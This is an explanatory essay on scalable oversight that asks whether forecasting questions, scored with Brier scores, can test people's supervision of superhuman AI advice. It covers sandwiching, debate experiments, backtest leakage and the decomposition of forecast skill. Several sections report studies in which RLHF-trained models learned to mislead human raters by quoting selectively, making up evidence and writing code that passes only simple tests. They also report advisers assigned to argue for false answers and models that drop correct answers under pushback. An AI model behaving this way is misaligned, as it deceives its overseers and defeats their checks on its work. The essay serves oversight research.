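# Whether forecasting questions capture the difficulty of supervising superhuman judgment

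## What makes superhuman judgment hard to supervise?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not do or fully check themselves. The supervisor is whoever decides whether to accept a system's answer. This is usually a person, though experiments often use a weaker AI model instead. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as overseeing systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

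Supervising AI is hardest when its judgment is superhuman, meaning better than that of the best available people on questions where they cannot simply check the answer. Examples include which of two research directions will produce better results and whether a policy will do what its backers expect. To compare methods of supervision, researchers need test questions that nobody in the experiment can answer but that somebody can eventually grade. Questions about future events meet both conditions. How far success on these questions would generalize to supervising AI advice in general depends on what makes that supervision hard.

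Part of the problem already exists. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. It found no documented case of a leading AI company using the field's protocols in production. Researchers disagree sharply about how hard the problem will get. In an August 2026 debate (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that current human institutions cannot align superhuman AI, and Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent one of the main oversight methods, signalled strong disagreement.

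### When approval and correctness come apart

Developers train most chatbots partly on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's outputs. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and then adjust the chatbot until its outputs score well with the reward model. This method uses approval as a proxy for quality, which works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones.

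People sometimes misjudge what an AI has done, even on simple tasks. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a 2017 case in which people watched video of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. In some clips the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The raters approved, and their feedback reinforced the wrong behaviour.

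A little algebra shows why more training does not fix this. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the rate at which the supervisor approves correct answers, and $f$ the rate at which the supervisor approves wrong ones. The approval rate is

$$A = ct + (1-c)f.$$

Training pushes $A$ up, and it can do so by raising $c$ or $f$. A supervisor who catches every error holds $f$ at zero, so wrong answers are never rewarded. But if a supervisor has $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$, and the model is right half the time, approval is 60%. If the model's wrong answers then become more convincing and $f$ rises to 0.65, approval rises to 72.5%, even though the model is wrong just as often.

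Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on approval signals in two tasks: two-choice questions about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and programming problems. They then paid people to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes per question and ten per program. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points depending on the set-up, but correctness barely changed. In one of the reading set-ups, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

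The trained models quoted selectively, made up evidence, and wrote programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try, although nobody had told them to mislead. Much of this depended on the supervisors' time limit. Readers without a time limit had set the answer key, so the researchers had deliberately made the supervisors weaker. The result shows what training does when approval differs from truth, but not how much the two differ when a real expert supervises a real task.

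### Sandwiching

In 2021 no language model was better than the best experts at anything like giving advice, so researchers had no superhuman adviser to practise supervising. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a way round this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than one group of people but less than a second group, the experts. The less expert group works with the model and tries to get reliable answers out of it. The experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result.

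Cotra's running example is medical advice. GPT-3 had absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with much debunked research and many forum posts. Cotra asks whether a group with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. The group might ask each question in several ways and keep the answers that stay consistent and come with sensible reasons. Doctors would then grade the answers.

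Without the doctors, the experiment would have no result, because a group that had succeeded and a group that had been fooled would both say they were satisfied. The design needs a source of truth that stays hidden from the supervisor until the supervisor has committed to an answer.

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of the idea, using answer keys instead of live experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help and another 100 without it. The two tasks used questions from specialist exams (the MMLU benchmark) and questions about short stories that participants had too little time to read (QuALITY).

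| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with an unreliable assistant did better than either they or the assistant did alone, but still fell well short of the experts. They were also overconfident, which nobody could have known without the answer key. When the participants' pooled answer to an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

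The study was small, with results from four people per task. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each task for outscoring the model without help. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removes one of the main difficulties, which is working out for yourself when a method has become reliable enough to trust.

Sandwiching also fails when a model outperforms every human, for example at picking stocks, because no expert is left to form the upper slice. Cotra expects that methods that have worked across many subjects and levels of human skill would probably keep working just past the best humans. That may be right, but it is an extrapolation, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give some reason for caution. They had language models play four games in which a weaker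 model tries to catch out a stronger one, and used the results to estimate how well a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a somewhat stronger model, would do. At a gap of 400 rating points, which in chess gives the stronger player about ten wins in eleven, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success in a debating game and at most 13.5% in the other three. The chances were lower at wider gaps.

### Five difficulties

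"The supervisor knows less than the model" covers several different predicaments, and a test can contain some of them without the others.

1. The supervisor cannot produce the answer: a patient could not have worked out the diagnosis.
2. The supervisor cannot check the answer: a crowd worker reads a new result in string theory.
3. The supervisor cannot find a flaw buried in long work: page 140 of a flood-defence plan mixes up feet and metres.
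4. The supervisor may never see an outcome: a ministry adopts one of two school reforms and never learns how the other would have gone.
5. The supervisor may face a model that argues to persuade: an adviser with a wrong answer cites only the studies that favour it.

Being unable to produce an answer is often the mildest of these difficulties, because a supervisor may still be able to check one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses the standard computer science example of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a long logical formula makes the whole formula true. Finding such an assignment can take an astronomically long search, but anyone who is given one can easily check it. Much of the formal theory of scalable oversight assumes that problems have some feature that makes answers checkable in this way. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in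 *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used the same difference between finding and checking answers in competition mathematics. They trained a scoring model on easier problems only, then used it to choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem in a test that included much harder ones. A 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% right this way. Mathematics suits this method because each step is either valid or not.

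The string theory example comes from *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where Carlsmith doubts that average crowd workers could evaluate such research even with AI help. AI help with evaluation has a mixed record so far. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites an AI critic that outperformed individual human reviewers, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

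People can check some work well without a written standard. For example, they can recognise a bus in a photograph, though nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" only for work that has no clear criteria and on which human judgment is also systematically wrong. Its central example is weighing what a body of research implies.

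A buried flaw is hard to catch for a different reason, which is that the supervisor could check any single step but cannot check them all. Suppose an analysis has 200 steps, each with an independent 99.5% chance of being right. The chance that all 200 are right is $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%. If there is only one error, a reviewer who checks 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it. After training on approval, the errors won't be in random places. Wen and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full test suites averaged 34. If a model learns to write programs that pass the simple tests, the remaining faults will be ones that only the other tests would catch. The flaw also may not be in any single step. Bowkis and colleagues point out that ten sound studies that share an assumption can lead to a badly overconfident conclusion if the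 reader counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

Bad judgments usually get corrected once people see how things turn out. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety research cannot rely on this kind of correction, because people may discover that a safety assessment was over-optimistic only by releasing a dangerous system. The more mundane problem with much policy advice is that there is no data on what would have happened under a different policy.

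A persuasive adviser can be worse for a judge than no adviser. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure how much better an adviser does by arguing for the truth than by lying. If a judge gives the adviser's answer a probability of 0.8 when the adviser is truthful and 0.6 when it is lying, honesty has an advantage of $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6 \approx 0.29$. At zero, the adviser does equally well by lying. In their trial, truth had less of an advantage when the judge questioned a single adviser than when the judge answered with no adviser. The trial was small, with 100 grade-school arithmetic questions and one weak model as judge, and they warn that methods that do well in such tests may do well only where a known right answer exists.

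Human judges also have trouble with a lone adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two advisers on opposite sides. Some of that gap comes from the experiments' design, since the researchers assigned the lone adviser to the wrong side half the time, while a judge with two advisers always heard the right side. But many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

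Challenging a model's answer is an unreliable way to check it. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the bare question "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of models' answers, though it contained no information. A supervisor who is wrong can therefore talk a model out of a right answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns of the opposite error, misplaced deference by people who believe that the system knows more than they do.

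### Forecasting questions and how to score them

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with written rules for deciding the answer and a date by which the answer is due. An example is "Will Kenya's central bank announce a cut in its policy rate before 1 July 2027?", provided the rules say which announcements count. The question resolves when it gets a definite answer under those rules. "Will Kenya's economy do well?" might never resolve, because it doesn't define "well" or set a deadline. In a sandwiching experiment, the resolution can replace the experts, such as doctors, who check the answers, and nobody, including the experimenter, can see it beforehand.

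Forecasters answer with probabilities, and the usual way to grade them is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For $N$ questions with stated probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $o_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not),

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

The score is the squared error of the forecast, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

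The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so has an expected score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$, while exaggerating to 90% worsens it to $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$. In general, someone who believes $q$ but says $p$ has an expected score that is $(p-q)^2$ higher than if they had said $q$.

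Many schemes that look sensible lack this property. Wen and colleagues paid people to judge programs. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict at 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. A judge who is 70% sure expects $6.60 from claiming certainty and $3.40 from the more honest 75%. Even a judge with no idea expects $5 from claiming certainty. The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they say that the scheme is not a proper scoring rule and that readers should not treat the stated confidences as true probabilities.

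Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. In forecasting, being "better than the best available people" can mean having a lower average Brier score than superforecasters on the same questions, with forecasts made at the same time. The phrase has no such concrete meaning for most kinds of advice.

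## Why test supervision on forecasts, and what have such tests found?

Most experiments on supervising AI use questions that the researchers can already answer, which makes grading easy. But as with sandwiching, nobody can write an answer key for advice that goes beyond the best experts. The AI may also have seen the answers in training, and researchers often have to artificially limit what the supervisor knows, by hiding a passage or, as Bowman and colleagues did, setting a time limit.

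### The case for forecasts

Experimenters don't have to hide the answer to a question about the future. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI-Augmented Predictions* that neither the language model nor the experimenters can know the answer while the experiment is running. The supervisor really doesn't know the answer, and the adviser has only its judgment to rely on. The method would also keep working if AI became better at forecasting than any person, because experimenters could score a superhuman forecast as easily as an amateur's by comparing it with the outcome, such as a central bank's announcement.

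Grading is also easy, since a single announcement of the outcome is enough to grade every forecast on the question. The prose that accompanies a forecast has no effect on its Brier score, whereas Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, writes that fluent AI-assisted prose can sway expert graders.

The questions cover many subjects. Those in the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues ranged from a US transport share index to the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea, and Ming's questions covered economics, international relations and business. Many such questions require people to weigh conflicting evidence, so they resemble policy advice more than programming problems do. The results may still not generalize. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that forecasting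 sites favour topics that interest competitive forecasters. They see little evidence that doing well on current benchmarks reflects a general forecasting ability.

The main practical cost is the wait, which can be months or years.

### A supervision experiment, step by step

With the earlier question about a rate cut by Kenya's central bank, an experiment could go like this:

1. The supervisor reads the question and some background and writes down a probability, say 40%.
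2. The AI separately records its own probability, say 75%.
3. The supervisor questions the AI about its forecast. In another version, the supervisor hears two AI advisers, one arguing that the bank will cut and the other that it won't.
4. The supervisor writes down a final probability, say 65%.
5. When the question resolves, the researchers score all three forecasts.

If the bank cuts, the Brier scores are 0.36 for the supervisor alone, 0.0625 for the AI alone and 0.1225 for the two together. One question is weak evidence, so the researchers would average the scores over hundreds of questions. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses the same sequence in an online game. Participants play city managers who make a forecast from a task card, can hear from one or two advisers, and then revise their forecast.

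The researchers should also hide prediction-market prices from everyone involved. Paleka and colleagues warn that an AI that seems to match human forecasters may have copied them. A supervisor who can look up the market price also has an independent check on the AI's forecast, which supervisors don't have for most real advice.

The supervisor's final forecasts can be compared with several baselines, and beating each one would show something different.

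| Baseline | What it would show if the supervisor's final forecasts were better |
|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | The advice was useful, though copying the AI could have the same effect |
| AI alone | The supervisor added something |
| Average of their two first forecasts | The conversation did more than arithmetic could |
| Supervisor who sees only the AI's number | The AI's arguments helped |

Only the first of these is easy to beat. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), forecasts by GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17 to 28% more accurate when the models were given the median human forecast, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts was even more accurate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a tournament in which people and models predicted how new ventures would do. Combining the best human expert's predictions with the best model's was no better than using that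 model's predictions alone. The people and models in that tournament did not talk to each other, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from conversation.

Whether a supervisor can improve on a more accurate AI depends on how much their errors overlap. Let $S$ and $A$ be the Brier scores of the supervisor and the AI, and let $C$ be the average product of their errors. A final forecast that puts weight $w$ on the AI and $1-w$ on the supervisor has the score

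$$w^2A + (1-w)^2S + 2w(1-w)C.$$

Giving the supervisor some weight can improve on the AI alone only if $C$ is smaller than $A$. Suppose $S = 0.20$ and $A = 0.14$. If $C = 0.11$, the best weight on the AI is 0.75, and the score improves from 0.14 to 0.1325. If $C = 0.15$, giving the supervisor any weight makes the score worse. A supervisor who is less accurate than the AI can therefore still help, but only if the supervisor's errors differ from the AI's.

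When an AI adviser is honest and forecasts better than its supervisor, the supervisor may do best to defer to it, and then adds nothing to the score. Supervision matters most when the adviser is mistaken or misleading, so a good test needs some advisers like that.

### Dishonest advisers when nobody has the answer

Researchers who have an answer key can tell an adviser to defend a wrong answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with factual claims about COVID-19. Participants judged whether a claim was true, discussed it with GPT-4o, and then judged it again. In sessions with a single adviser, the researchers assigned GPT-4o the false side about half the time. Of the participants who started out right, 49.3% stayed right after it argued against them, while 74.7% of those who started out wrong changed to the right answer after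 it argued for the truth. The advice was persuasive either way, and participants could only partly tell good advice from bad.

An answer key also lets researchers choose questions to suit each person. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used questions that each participant had already answered confidently, some correctly and some incorrectly. On the final question the adviser always disagreed with the participant, so it argued for the correct answer half the time.

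None of this is possible on an open forecasting question. Researchers can tell an adviser to argue that Kenya's central bank will cut rates, but they can't know whether that is the wrong side. Even the outcome doesn't show whether the adviser misled the supervisor. If the true chance of a cut was 30%, an adviser who talked the supervisor into 90% gave bad advice, even if the bank then cut rates.

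One way around this is to reward persuasion. The researchers first ask the model for its own probability and reward it for accuracy. They then assign it a side at random and reward it for moving the supervisor towards that side. Suppose the model correctly puts the chance of a cut at 30%. A supervisor who hears honest advice ends up at 35%, and one who hears the persuasive case for a cut ends up at 60%. By the formula for proper scoring in the previous section, their expected Brier scores are worse than the best possible by $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and $0.30^2 = 0.09$ respectively. Over many questions, the gap in scores between supervisors who hear honest advice and those who hear persuasion would measure how much persuasion harms their forecasts. This design suits two opposed advisers, since the researchers can reward each for winning without knowing which is right.

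The other way is a backtest, which uses questions that have already resolved and withholds later information from the forecaster. Because the researchers know the outcomes, they can tell an adviser to defend the wrong side and get results the same day.

### How backtests leak

A backtest works only if the forecaster really has no later information. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this can fail.

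The choice of questions can reveal the answers. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021. A forecaster who knows that it is being graded in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. One paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of flaw.

Search engines can also leak information from after a cutoff date. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 ranked US politics high, though the date had no such association until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Another search returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October 2024.

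The model's training data may also include information from after its stated cutoff, the date when the data supposedly ends. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and at first answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of their meeting that month. The date may have been a good guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October.

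A small leak can improve a score a lot. Suppose an honest forecast would give 40% to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If half-remembered news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. In general, a leak that moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome removes a share $w(2-w)$ of the honest Brier score, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

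They also measured the effect of leaks by planting them in training data. They trained one copy of an open model on 95 million tokens of text that included news-style documents reporting the outcomes of the events in 988 forecasting questions, and a second copy on the same text with the outcomes removed. One revealing document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063.

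Detecting leaks in real models is harder. The usual check is whether a model does better on questions that resolved before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still failed, apparently because models know more about the months just before their cutoff and so do better on questions that resolve soon after it. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate this legitimate advantage from leakage. Researchers also need an outside reference, such as a similar model known not to have seen the answers.

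They found one clear sign of leakage using such references. GPT-5.5's advantage over archived live forecasts by earlier OpenAI models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. That is large for a Brier score, but in their test with planted leakage, the same kind of estimate was about twice the true average leak. They found no significant leakage in five other models that had looked suspicious on the simple check, but the tests could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05.

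A cruder method is to remove questions whose outcomes the models may already have known. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and flagged 27.1% as probable leaks because all three models were nearly certain and right. Without those questions, the models' Brier scores worsened from 0.161–0.183 to 0.212–0.248. This method overstates leakage because some of the flagged questions will have been easy. The Metaculus crowd's score also worsened without them, from 0.084 to 0.100, even though the crowd forecast before the outcomes were known.

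Leaks are a particular problem in a test of supervision because an AI adviser that remembers the outcome isn't exercising judgment. The test becomes another quiz in which the AI has the answer. Human supervisors may remember the outcome too. Backtests are useful for practising a method quickly, but researchers should repeat important results on questions that are still open.

### What the forecasting experiments found

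Few experiments have directly tested supervision on forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) cites two experiments on people who forecast with an AI's help, one of them a small pilot. No published experiment seems to have had people hear AI advisers debate an unresolved question, or to have rewarded an adviser for changing a human forecaster's mind.

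Schoenegger and colleagues ran the larger of the two trials in November 2023. They had 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the dollar–rouble exchange rate at the end of December, and randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots. The first was GPT-4 Turbo, told to reason like a superforecaster. The second was the same model, told to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model that would not give forecasts.

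People with the good assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the deliberately bad one had 28% less, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a follow-up analysis that left out a question about Bitcoin, the improvement was larger with the good assistant (41%) than with the bad one (29%).

The bad assistant may have helped people even if they did not filter out its mistakes, because advice that is wrong by a factor of six can still help someone who would otherwise be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Asked directly how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea that month, the bad assistant overshot by 471%, against 20% for the good assistant. But participants could enter any number, and some guesses were so wild that, before the researchers trimmed the extremes, the groups' results on certain questions differed by up to three orders of magnitude.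 The researchers also did not score the assistants' own forecasts on the same scale as the participants', so the trial shows that advice helped but not whether people improved on it.

Ming's pilot does include that comparison. Participants worked in teams of three, and each forecast ten questions from a pool of 30 on the prediction market Polymarket. All 30 resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams had help from one of four language models, and the models also forecast every question alone. Ming afterwards sorted the people with AI help by how they had used it.

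| Forecaster | Number of people | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 0.147 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people who had AI help averaged a score of about 0.136, slightly better than people alone and much worse than the AI alone. The nine who used the AI to check a guess they had already made did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. This is worrying because many people would take supervision to mean checking the AI against one's own opinion.

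The nine who reasoned back and forth did better than any of the four models. This is the most encouraging result so far for human supervisors, but the evidence is weak. Ming identified the groups after the fact, and people in the successful group also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning ability, so the method may not have caused their success. A separate group of 30 people worked with a model that asked questions and withheld answers. More of them reasoned back and forth (30%, against 21%), and those who did were about as accurate as the original nine, at 0.042. Users rated this model 1 or 2 out of 10.

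#### Deliberation among AI forecasters

Other experiments use only AI forecasters and test whether they improve by reading each other's reasoning. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this on 202 resolved Metaculus questions, all published after the models' training cutoffs. Each model in a group of three made a forecast, read the other two models' forecasts and reasons, and then revised its own. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one model.

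Each group's score was the log loss of its median forecast, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so lower is better. When all members had the same information, the mixed groups improved from 0.501 to 0.481 ($p = 0.017$), which means the typical probability they gave to the true outcome rose from about 61% to 62%. The groups of identical models got slightly worse, but not significantly. The gain is small, and one significant result in four comparisons is not strong evidence.

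Spiro's data suggest why identical models might gain so little, and why even mixed groups might not gain much. The forecast errors of the three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two perfect forecasters would give the same probabilities and so have the same errors whenever chance went against them. But all three models also shared a real bias towards "yes".

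Different evidence can make up for a lack of different models. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave copies of one model some documents in common and some that only one copy could see at first. The copies then exchanged arguments along with the documents they cited. In a simple version of their mathematical model, if a fraction $\rho$ of the evidence is shared, the correlation between two copies' errors is

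$$\frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2 + (1-\rho)^2}.$$

It is 1 when they share everything, 0.9 when they share three quarters and 0.5 when they share half.

This method had Brier scores 13% better than the strongest alternative on 250 Polymarket questions and 18% better on 231 questions from another benchmark. The second figure is more reliable because the researchers had tuned the final adjustment on the first set. When all the copies read the same documents, most of the gain disappeared. On one question, copies with the same evidence all followed the same misleading document, and their Brier score was 0.46. When the evidence was divided among the copies, one kept to a different reading and persuaded the others, and the score improved to 0.07.

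Schneider and Schramm had also tried giving identical models different information, but this didn't help, probably because the models had little worth sharing. The information had not significantly improved even their first forecasts.

These results suggest that a second adviser helps supervision most when it brings something the first one lacks. But the forecasters were all peers trying to be accurate, so the experiments don't test whether a weaker judge can cope with a stronger adviser who is trying to win.

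#### Debate on questions with known answers

The closest evidence on that comes from debates about questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about it. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure was below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. With a single adviser, accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

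*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a format that would be easy to apply to forecasts, because no model is assigned a side to defend. One model solves a programming or logic problem and argues for its solution, a critic is free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. One independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

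In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges checked less when they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings.

The second condition may be hard to meet on forecasts. A judge can test a critic's claim that a program fails on a particular input by working through that input. If the critic claims instead that Kenya's central bank won't cut rates, the judge can check the inflation figures it cites and whether its forecasts contradict one another. But as Xu and colleagues note, no check made before a question resolves can verify the prediction itself.

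## Do forecast scores reward insight or only calibration?

Forecasters can improve their Brier scores by learning more about which events are likely, or just by learning how confident to be. Someone who gives a 95% chance to events that happen 80% of the time will score better by lowering their forecasts to 80%, even if they learn nothing else about those events. If most success on forecasting questions came from better-adjusted confidence, that success would show little about supervising advice on research or policy, where the supervisor has to work out which claims are right.

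In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate these two skills. Group the questions by the probability the forecaster stated. In group $k$, let $n_k$ be the number of questions, $P_k$ the stated probability and $f_k$ the share of events that happened. Let $\bar{o}$ be the share that happened across all $N$ questions. The formula, which Siegert derives in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, is then

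$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{outcome variance}}.$$

Calibration error is the gap between the forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happened. Discrimination is large when events given high probabilities happened much more often than those given low ones. It is subtracted because it improves the score, and lower scores are better. Outcome variance depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it.

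Suppose half of all events happen. Forecaster A always says 50%. Forecaster B says 80% for half the events and 20% for the rest, and the events in each group happen at those rates. Forecaster C sorts the events into the same two groups but says 95% where B says 80%, and 5% where B says 20%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
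| A (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B (80% and 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C (95% and 5%) | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

B gained 0.09 from its insight into which events were likelier. C has the same insight but loses 0.0225 of that gain through overconfidence. Anyone with access to C's record could fix this by changing each 95% to 80% and each 5% to 20%, and Siegert shows that calibration error is exactly the amount by which this correction improves the score. The same method could not turn A's forecasts into B's, because A gave every event the same probability. As Zhu and Ebert note, statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot improve discrimination.

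So a proper score rewards insight, which in this example improves the score four times as much as fixing C's overconfidence would. On harder questions, calibration can matter more. If the best available information can only separate events with a 60% chance from events with a 40% chance, insight improves the score by just 0.01. A forecaster who sorts those events perfectly but says 80% and 20% has a calibration error of 0.04 and scores 0.28, worse than A.

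A low score can also mean that the questions were easy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which applies Murphy's breakdown to AI forecasts on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, warns that a low Brier score does not by itself show how much a model knows about individual questions. If only 10% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09, which is better than B's 0.16, without any insight into which events will happen.

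The breakdown needs many questions. If every forecast is a different number, each group contains one event, so its frequency is 0 or 1 and discrimination looks perfect. Researchers usually pool similar forecasts into bins, but chance still inflates the estimates. With 100 questions in ten bins, and true chances of 80% or 20%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would appear to have a calibration error of about $10 \times 0.16/100 = 0.016$, nearly as large as C's.

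### Bias, information and noise

Serious forecasters read much the same news, so even if the score rewards insight, they may differ mainly in how consistently and how confidently they turn that news into probabilities.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, examined this question with data from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They explain their three terms with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the probability of two heads, which is 25%.

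- **Information:** a forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% or 50%, and this variation tracks the truth.
- **Bias:** a forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is too high.
- **Noise:** a forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation has nothing to do with the outcome.

Their statistical model estimates how much of each a group of forecasters has and how much each contributes to the group's Brier score. The table shows how much two other groups' scores would fall if they had the superforecasters' advantages, for forecasts made 30 days before the questions resolved.

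| Superforecasters' advantage | Over untrained individuals | Over trained teams |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | 23.5% | 16.9% |
| Less bias | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| More information | 8.1% | 6.4% |

More information accounts for less than a fifth of the modelled advantage in both comparisons. It may matter even less for long-range questions. Sixty days before resolution, superforecasters and ordinary trained teams differed little in information, and the difference grew only as the date approached. Satopää and colleagues suggest that superforecasters succeed more through discipline than through reading the news unusually well.

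This supports the objection, but the split understates the role of information. On a scale where 1 is omniscience, the superforecasters' information was 0.60 and the untrained individuals' was 0.32. The split attributes little of the superforecasters' advantage to this difference, partly because noise masks the effect of information on scores. In an example from the study, forecasters who say 0% or 100% at random average 0.5, and perfectly informed forecasters score 0. The method attributes 0.375 of this improvement to less noise and only 0.125 to more information, although nobody could average below 0.25 without information.

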